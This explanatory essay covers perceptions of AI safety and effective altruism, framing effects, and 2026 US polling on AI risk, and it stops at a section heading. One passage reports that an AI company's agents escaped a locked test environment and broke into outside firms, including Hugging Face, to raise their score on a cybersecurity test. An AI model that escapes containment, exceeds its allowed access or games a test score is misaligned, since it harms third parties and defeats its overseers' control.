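# How AI safety and effective altruism are perceived, and the rival ways of framing AI risk

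## The people who warn about AI, and what a frame does

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Some people in the field think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics call these people doomers, say their fear comes from science fiction, or complain that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Some suspect a plan to win rules that protect large companies. Others point to the ties many of these people have to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and time. For years the dispute was mostly among specialists, but by September 2026 the president of the United States and the heads of the largest AI companies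 had joined it.

### The parties

People who work on AI safety are spread across small research organisations, campaign groups and the AI companies themselves. METR, a research non-profit, measures what AI systems can do unaided, and Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability. Its president, Nate Soares, regularly criticises other safety advocates for understating the danger.

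An Agence France-Presse explainer in The Standard lists effective altruism's three big causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes risk from AI. The explainer also describes a neighbouring movement, rationalism, whose followers gathered online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone. Many people belong to both movements. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do humanity great good but could also destroy it.

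The overlap between EA and AI safety is large but partial. Someone can give a tenth of their income to malaria charities on EA grounds and have no opinion about AI, or fear AI without joining EA. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement. But Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the EA charity evaluator GiveWell, was once his roommate and later married his sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him. Whether Amodei counts as an effective altruist depends on whether one goes by beliefs, friends or membership, and people who argue about EA's influence often don't say which they are using.

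Several leaders of AI companies warn about the technology they sell, but the companies do not always take the same position. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts that in July 2026 Anthropic did not sign an open letter praising open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later, the company published its own position, in which Amodei stressed the danger of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with superior AI.

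AI ethics critics, among them the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, concentrate on present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse, and object to the emphasis on extinction. Other writers hold similar views but object mainly to corporate power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and believes he is sincere, but disagrees with him about who should have the power to slow development. Karpf wants public regulators who can compel companies to act and fine them, and he expects any outside monitor that depends on an AI company's goodwill to end up under that company's control. On that point he is closer to many safety campaigners than to Anthropic.

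Opposition to regulation comes from investors, some company executives and much of the Trump administration. The best-funded opposition group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors). The newsletter Obsolete reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave it $25 million, and that the head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took part in early conversations about industry-friendly policy. OpenAI says that Brockman is acting in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct the group. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Forlini attributes the administration's hostility to worries that regulation would cede ground to China and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI shares have pushed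 up.

Some officials also want to limit the pace of AI development. In a joint letter dated September 4, 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate on pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has promised a bill to pause it.

### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, and it is hard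 to place all these people in one philanthropic movement. Meta's leaders did not sign. The release also called it crucial to address the harms AI was already causing, which bears on the later charge that the signers ignored them.

CAIS explained on the page of its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found the most severe risks difficult to talk about. It kept the text short to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. The signers gave no probability, date or mechanism, so the statement is good evidence that eminent people held a view but weak evidence that the view is right.

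Three years later, a real incident became part of the argument. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its own AI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps without supervision) had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed a similar but less severe incident involving its own models. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

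A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" ("frontier" refers to the most capable AI models of the day). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun human understanding and control. They did not ask for a slowdown now, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate one in case it becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so OpenAI was backing preparations for a slowdown while its president was funding the campaign against regulation.

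The signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff totals from LinkedIn. Many of the signers were senior, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Employees who did not sign may still agree, but these figures do not support a claim that AI company staff as a whole hold this view.

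On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted a warning on X. He wrote that the builders of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Associated Press report in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) put the audience at more than 100 million people overnight, and opponents soon alleged that it had all been orchestrated. His claim was probably narrower than most of that audience understood. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN current models carry no risk of extinction; he fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right about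 what staff believe, and estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%.

Four days later came the essay that turned the worry into a proposal from a chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He set out three steps:

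1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei added that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump refused, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

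### What a frame does

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations count for more than others, without necessarily changing the facts stated. Druckman (2001) complains in *Implications of Framing Effects* that scholars use the word loosely. It covers at least two things, which the textbook chapter *Framing Theory* calls equivalency frames and emphasis frames. An equivalency frame rewords the same content. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's classic experiment, a disease threatens 600 people, and one programme will save 200 of them for certain, which means 400 will die. Most people chose that programme over a gamble when they read about lives saved, but most preferred the gamble when they read about deaths. An emphasis frame brings forward one relevant consideration rather than another. Arguments about AI risk rely almost entirely on this second kind, as when one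 newspaper treats a new AI law as a matter of safety and its rival treats it as a matter of competition with China.

Emphasis differs from persuasion in the ordinary sense. *Political Behavior*, a journal, published a paper on exactly this point, *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, which sets framing apart from older theories in which a speaker changes minds by changing beliefs. A little arithmetic shows the difference. Treat a person's attitude to a policy as a weighted sum,

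A = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃,

where each v is how good or bad the person believes one consequence to be, and each w is how much that consequence counts in the judgment. Take an invented voter who is asked about slowing AI development. She scores the reduction in catastrophic risk at +8, the lost economic growth at −4 and the advantage to China at −6. If her weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the sum is −2.4 and she opposes the slowdown. A speaker who gets her to dwell on the catastrophe might move the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The sum becomes +2.8. She now supports the slowdown, although she has not changed her mind about a single consequence. Another speaker might convince her that China would slow down too, so that −6 becomes 0. That is persuasion about a fact, and with her original weights it brings her from −2.4 to exactly neutral.

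Real conversations can change both what people believe and how much weight they give it, since a speaker who stresses a danger is often telling someone about it for the first time. The distinction is still useful because evidence can show that a belief is false but can't refute a weight in the same way.

Emphasis alone can greatly change the impression the July incident gives. The four accounts below are all consistent with what OpenAI disclosed.

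- **An extinction threat.** AI agents slipped out of human control and attacked strangers, and their successors will be far more capable. What counts is the direction of travel.
- **A film plot.** The machine escapes from the laboratory. What counts is how familiar this sounds, and the listener files it with other stories of the kind.
- **A sales pitch.** A company announces that its product is almost too powerful to contain, shortly before it offers shares to the public. What counts is who gains.
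- **A safety-engineering problem.** A test enclosure failed and the monitoring did not catch it in time. What counts is the cause of the fault and the repair, such as the extra monitoring that both companies promised.

Each version also adds a claim to the shared facts. The extinction version adds a forecast, and the sales version adds a claim about motive. People made the same claim about motive when Amodei's essay came out. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found readings of the essay that ranged from a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share offering to a proposal nowhere near strong enough. Evidence can bear on these claims even where it cannot settle what to emphasize.

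"Pacing the Frontier" was criticized as too mild and reported as more drastic than it was. Soares, whose comments thezvi quotes at length, objected to the words "To realize AI's potential" as "a framing device", because they present AI as a fine thing in need of a little care. If engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it. Soares was disputing the letter's emphasis, but CNN's report, which the Philadelphia station 6abc carried as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), misstated its request. The report's opening sentence claimed that the signers were urging the government to slow AI development, when they had asked for the means to do so later. A reader who objects to an immediate slowdown could reject the letter because of that sentence without disagreeing with anything in the letter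 itself.

One remedy is to separate the claims in such a text. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, finds three in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace development is a good way to address those risks. A sceptic can then accept one claim and reject another, which isn't possible when a label such as "doomer" lumps them together.

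### Five dismissals and what each one claims

Amodei writes that Anthropic's warnings have led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, at the public's expense. The five most common dismissals are quite different kinds of claims.

| Dismissal | Kind of claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
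| They are doomers | Truth | Catastrophe is much less likely than they think |
| It is science fiction | Origin | The fear comes from stories, without evidence behind it |
| It is a distraction | Effects | Talk of extinction takes attention and money from present harms |
| It is regulatory capture | Motives | Companies raise the alarm to get rules that protect them |
| It is an EA cause | The people involved | The worriers belong to a strange or untrustworthy movement |

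Only the claim about truth contradicts the warning itself. A fear can begin in a novel and turn out to be justified, and a company can profit from saying something accurate. Still, most people cannot examine an AI model themselves and have to decide whom to believe, so it is reasonable for them to ask about a speaker's motives and associations. These matter much less when the speaker reports a break-in that the victim can confirm.

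The labels also shift in meaning. "Doomer" can mean that someone overestimates the risk or that he is gloomy by temperament. The charge of regulatory capture often combines a claim about motive with a separate claim about effects, since a rule that a company's leaders sincerely want for safety's sake may still hurt its smaller rivals. Karpf distinguishes the two claims better than most. He grants that Amodei means what he says, but argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic.

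## What the public believes about AI risk

Just under two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity's future. Far fewer think it probably will, and in a poll that ended in early June 2026, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. The numbers are far apart because the pollsters asked about different things, so both campaigners for slowing AI down and their opponents can quote real polls in their favor.

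### Belief, worry, salience and support

Pollsters measure belief by asking whether something is true or how likely it is. In September 2026 the London firm Public First, polling for Politico, asked Americans how great a risk there was that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The possible answers included "significant" and "almost certain", but someone can pick "significant" without worrying about it.

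People worry less about AI's effect on themselves than on the country. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on October 5, 2026, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. But only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year, according to Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. A softer question, which asked people how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, got a higher number. In February and March, 29% of adults were very or somewhat worried, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, but 30% had no job at the time. Among the rest, about four in ten were worried.

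Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues, so a pollster who wants to measure it has to make them choose. The news service The Center Square showed 2,527 registered voters a list of 21 issues on October 5–7, 2026, and asked for their top three. Rowland's *Poll* reports that inflation came first with 46%, while 13% chose the national debt and government spending. Asking how concerned people are about each issue in turn doesn't make them choose, because a respondent can be very concerned about all of them. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) used that method in a survey of 5,062 adults from September 28 to October 4. Half were "very concerned" about the role of AI in the economy, but more were very concerned about gas and energy prices (74%) and the price of food and consumer goods (73%).

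People support a policy when they want a particular thing done. In June and July 2026, Annenberg asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, and 68% answered too little and 8% too much. Annenberg did not specify in the question what the regulation would contain or what anyone would have to give up for it.

### Could, might and probably will

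Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to the 63% behind the headline, or 37% without those who answered "moderate". Nobody knows what "moderate" meant to the people who chose it. One may have meant a one-in-five chance and another a one-in-a-thousand chance.

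Reuters and Ipsos worded their question differently and got nearly the same total. In their October survey, 62% of 3,526 registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whose posts thezvi reprints, reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". This wording is weak in two ways, because a threat may never materialize and voters only had to think it likely that AI could pose one.

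Fewer than half as many people say the disaster itself is likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Later news probably explains little of the gap. The poll came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Reuters and Ipsos found roughly the same share fearing for humankind in August 2025 and October 2026, before and after the break-in, the resignation and the essay. Most Americans, then, think an AI catastrophe is possible, and between a quarter and two-fifths seem to think it likely or at least a serious prospect.

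Polls from before 2025 gave similar results on this point. In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) gives the sample as 4,415 adults and adds a YouGov poll from that April, in which almost 70% endorsed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The wording and populations differ from those of the 2026 polls, so a difference of a point or two isn't meaningful. Still, the belief is clearly older than most of the evidence people now cite for it. Opponents who say that campaigners stirred up the fear in September 2026 are wrong about the date, and safety advocates can't present the 62% as a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

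Americans' overall opinion of AI improved and then worsened. Napolitan News, a polling outlet, asked registered voters the same question in June 2023, July 2025 and March 2026. Based on the changes it reports (Napolitan News, 2026), the share who thought AI programs were at least somewhat good for America rose from 35% to 48% and then fell to 39%, while the share who thought them bad fell from 34% to 28% and then rose to 39%. Gallup's (2026) survey with Bentley University similarly found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most sharply among young adults. The decline had begun by March, four months before OpenAI's disclosure, so something other than rogue agents must have started it.

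Comparable questions from other countries are scarcer. On July 18–20, 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked 2,189 British adults aged 16 to 75 whether "the advance of AI threatens the current structure of society", and 56% agreed, 16% disagreed and 22% chose neither. This is a milder belief than the American one, because mass unemployment would threaten the structure of society without killing anyone. The two percentages therefore do not show that Britons are calmer. The number of people who use AI is also a poor measure of approval. Ipsos (2026) found across many countries that a strong majority don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about one adult in four uses a chatbot daily, while more adults expect AI to affect society badly than well.

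Public First also asked Americans about AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity. About half thought these leaders genuinely believe it, while another 26% thought such statements were marketing, meant to make the products seem more powerful or important.

### High agreement, modest salience

Shor's figures show that people can expect serious harm from AI without making it a top priority. He found that 64% thought AI could threaten humanity's survival and 80% expected it to cause widespread job loss within five to ten years. Yet he said AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues among voters' priorities, about level with crime. The posts as thezvi reprints them don't include field dates or a sample size, so the exact rank is less reliable than the general picture, which other polls support.

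One might suppose that the people who fear extinction and the people who rank AI low are different people. The Argument's poll rules this out. In it 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so without putting AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both. The share who gave AI top billing was therefore

- among voters who thought extinction likely, 2 ÷ 27, or about 7%;
- among all other voters, (6 − 2) ÷ (100 − 27), or about 5%.

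The Argument rounds its percentages, so either result could be off by a few points. Even so, voters who expected the end of humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

In the weighted sum used earlier to explain framing, a belief question measures how bad someone thinks a consequence would be and whether they think it will happen, while a ranking question comes closer to measuring the weight. Several things can keep the weight low. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Karlyn Bowman, a scholar of public opinion, similarly told Rowland that people don't think about the national debt from day to day, whereas "we all feel" rising prices. A sense of helplessness may matter too. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he expected AI to keep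 evolving whatever he did.

Another explanation is that many respondents have no settled view and pick an answer when a pollster asks. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that all the recent hostility to AI would survive an adjustment for salience, and his doubt is more credible because he wants the public to be alarmed. Annenberg has evidence against the strong version of this explanation. It interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and correlated their two answers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the United States, close to the 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, which is a matter of fact. People seem to hold a general attitude to AI that lasts for months, but Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and answers on that may well be less stable.

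An issue's rank also depends on how concerned people are about other issues, so concern about AI can grow a great deal while its rank stays the same. The share of Americans who were very concerned about gas and energy prices rose from 43% in January 2026 to 74% in early October, after the outbreak of conflict with Iran. The October figure, from YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026), was a record.

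News changes an issue's salience much faster than it changes beliefs. Shor reported that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. At about the same time, Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of respondents who feared for humankind had barely changed since 2025. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Such attention may not last. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans told Gallup in the month after September 11, 2001 that terrorism was their top concern. By August 2026, the share was below 1%. But no attack of that size recurred in those 25 years, and AI incidents may be more common.

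Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two survey waves, while expectations about AI's effect on the country did not change significantly. This fits Jain's explanation, because a data centre makes noise and uses electricity near voters' homes.

### Too fast, slower or paused

Most recent polls are about the pace of AI. In October 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or about right, and the Los Angeles Times reported the result in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Earlier in the year, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* covered similar questions.

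| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026, voters | 60% | about 30% | 6% | not given |
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23, 2026, adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | not given |

The Pew and AP-NORC polls can't show whether opinion stayed the same or softened between February and October, because the pollsters handled undecided people differently. Excluding the 16% of Pew's respondents who weren't sure raises the share who said "too quickly" from 63% to 75% (63 ÷ 84). The same calculation for AP-NORC gives 65%. In Public First's April poll, a lower share, 44%, said AI was developing too quickly, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), a blog's repost of Politico's article.

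Polls disagree about which age group is more worried about AI. Fox News found voters over 65 more likely than those under 30 to say things were going too fast, while AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. Gallup found that young adults soured on AI during 2026, but Annenberg had already found them the most pessimistic group in February and March. Fox asked about the *use* of AI and AP-NORC about its *development*, which may explain some of the disagreement.

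Thinking AI is going too fast does not commit anyone to a remedy. In September 2026 pollsters offered at least three:

- **A slowdown.** In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. About a third were unsure or did not answer.
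- **A pause.** Public First gave people a reason on each side. Some 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.
- **A stop.** Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it, according to the full headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll report dated September 18. Most of them also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

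Nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured "slowing or stopping" AI development, according to a post on X that thezvi reprints. That figure combines two positions, so it doesn't show that most of the country supports a ban. Support for a pause was near 70% in a YouGov poll from April 2023 and 48% in a Public First poll, but the difference doesn't show that support has collapsed, because the polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of development, while Public First presented respondents with the benefits of continuing.

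Support for regulation is broad and has grown slowly. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that in March 2026, 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In an August 2025 probability sample of 4,446 adults, 68% supported government regulation to ensure public safety and 61% supported it to ensure economic stability (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). By October 2026, majorities in both parties supported stricter regulation. Opposition to letting AI choose the targets of military strikes rose from 49% to 57% between the August 2025 and October 2026 surveys, even though fear for humankind stayed level.

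Survey questions that mention no tradeoffs tend to overstate support for a policy. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and it is hard to imagine a voter disagreeing. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of the rest of the world first. Shor says that large majorities in both parties support immediate government action even after hearing about the risk from China. The last two are better tests of support, although neither required people to accept a lost job or a smaller pension in exchange for safety.

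### How the questionnaire shapes the answer

Polls that leave out a middle answer make the public look more hostile to AI than it is. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would "do more good than harm" in education or the reverse. In June and July, Annenberg included a middle answer, asking whether AI's impact on education over ten years would be positive, negative or equally both.

| | Good or positive | Equal | Harm or negative | Don't know |
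|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 27% | not offered | 64% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 29% | 25% | 40% | 7% |

The favourable share is nearly identical in the two surveys, so almost all of Annenberg's middle group seems to come from people Quinnipiac would have counted as expecting harm. The surveys differ in date and time horizon, but a single NBC News poll shows a similar pattern. NBC interviewed 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 2026, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. Asked how they felt about AI, 46% of the same voters were negative, 26% were favourable, and more than a quarter were neither.

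Answers about the pace of AI also depend on the options offered. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, which gave people two choices, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant going slower, and 23% wanted speed despite possible mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Mentioning mistakes probably made speed less popular. Yet the 23% is still several times the share who say AI is moving too slowly when they can also answer "about right", so a forced choice can increase support for both sides.

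Agree-or-disagree statements have a different fault, known as acquiescence, which is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 64.4% agreed that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human, and 65.9% agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. Respondents weren't agreeing with everything, since only 39.7% agreed that AI would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't. The two popular statements can both be true, but reporting only one would have made the public seem either too gloomy or too enthusiastic.

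A poll's sponsor can influence the results by choosing the questions, so it rarely needs to falsify anything. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that favours strict limits on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause "until safety is proven". Public First found much lower support for a pause, 48%, eleven months later, even though the news was far more alarming by then. The words "until safety is proven" probably explain a good part of the difference, because they imply that a pause would bring safety and give respondents no reason to oppose one. The institute's results do not differ wildly from those of neutral pollsters, and its preference shows mainly in its choice of questions.

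Chance produces differences as well. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p at one half and n at 2,064, this comes to 2.2 percentage points, the margin that Public First states. It covers only random sampling error, so a loaded question put to a million people would have a tiny margin and still mislead. The margin for the difference between two polls is larger. Reuters and Ipsos reported that the share of Americans who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. If the August sample was as large as September's, a change of up to about 3.8 points could be due to chance, so the rise may be real, but these two polls do not establish it.

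The timing of interviews matters most for judging how an event changed opinion. The September polls were taken within days of Coxon's post and Amodei's essay. Even where a pollster had asked the same question in August, as Reuters and Ipsos had, a single poll taken so soon afterwards can't distinguish a lasting change from a brief reaction to frightening headlines. Annenberg's second wave ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If the centre interviews the same people again, it can measure how much each person's opinion has changed.

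## How effective altruism's reputation affects AI safety

Effective altruism began as an attempt to find which charities do the most good for the money. By September 2026 the Pentagon was attacking it on X as an obstacle to American dominance in AI. Opponents of regulation treat the movement's bad reputation as a reason to disregard warnings about AI. Whether they are right depends on how closely the warnings are tied to the movement, and on whether a movement's reputation is evidence of what AI will do.

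### From malaria nets to AI

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made effective altruism's founding argument in 1972. He reasoned that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up money and comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good a charity does, whereas other evaluators at the time looked at overheads and executive pay. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least 10% of their income.

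Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, reports that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends and that GiveWell expects the money to save over 340,000 lives, or one for about every $7,600. But in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) puts the donations at $1.4 billion for the same number of lives, or about $4,100 each, and he doesn't explain the difference.

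Some members applied the same arithmetic to the far future. Longtermism is the view that protecting people who may live then is a key moral priority of our time. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives on average (10¹² × 10⁻⁶), about three times GiveWell's total. But nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of extinction, so a guess about it can outweigh the benefit of any number of malaria nets. Critics also object on moral grounds. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, a hostile commentary, argues that the welfare of trillions of hypothetical beings can override the needs and rights of people alive today.

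People can worry about AI without accepting longtermism. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now living would mean 80 million deaths on average, without counting anyone unborn. Rejecting longtermism removes one reason to care about extinction but doesn't affect how likely it is.

Wealthy donors from the effective altruism movement funded jobs and research on the dangers of AI, as well as some of the companies building it. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gave through the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Donors from the movement also helped finance the start of Anthropic. The Economist's leader,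 republished by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, says the reasoning was that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. It adds that effective altruists probably sped AI up by creating more AI companies, and so more competition.

Effective altruism's ties to Anthropic are personal as well as financial. Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, now works there, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document on how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, was once married to MacAskill. Scribner reports that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

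Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it. He told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

### Who belongs, and who has heard of it

Effective altruists don't resemble the American electorate. Forlini gives these figures from a 2024 survey by the movement's own online forum:

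- 70% lean left;
- 68.8% are men;
- 75% are white;
- the average age is 32.4.

Most are also highly educated. Nobody has a complete list of effective altruists to sample from, so these percentages describe only the people who answered. Keen members may have been more likely to answer than casual ones.

Effective altruism is easy to mock. Its typical member is a young, well-educated man who tries to calculate what other people ought to care about. Some members have also published conclusions that most people find bizarre. In a 2015 article, which Dossier recounts with some relish, MacAskill and Askell argued that killing wild predators such as lions could reduce animal suffering. Other members support open borders. A politician who wants to present fear of AI as the hobby of a left-wing elite can quote members' own words.

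Still, few voters may know whom he is talking about. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* surveyed 6,130 people in April 2022, before the scandal that made the movement notorious, and weighted the results to represent the US population. About 19% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks on whether they knew what it was, and the researchers suspected that even this figure was too high. YouGov later reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* called that result "exceptionally unlikely to be true" because it was so close to the 19% who had merely claimed awareness. People may say they know the term because both words are ordinary English and the phrase sounds familiar.

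The newest claim about public opinion of the movement is more favorable. Singer, citing an Economist article of October 1, 2026, writes that most people familiar with effective altruism's tenets support it. He gives no percentage, question wording or sample size. People who know a movement's tenets are also more likely than most to have sought it out because it appealed to them. An ordinary poll may include very few of them. If 2.6% of people still know what effective altruism is, a sample of 1,000 contains about 26 of them, and the margin of error for a result near 50% is 19 points. The share has probably risen since September 2026, when the US government's attacks on the movement began to publicize it, but by how much is unknown.

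Effective altruism's reputation matters more among officials, journalists, donors and people choosing a career than among voters, who are much less likely to have an opinion of it.

### The damage from FTX

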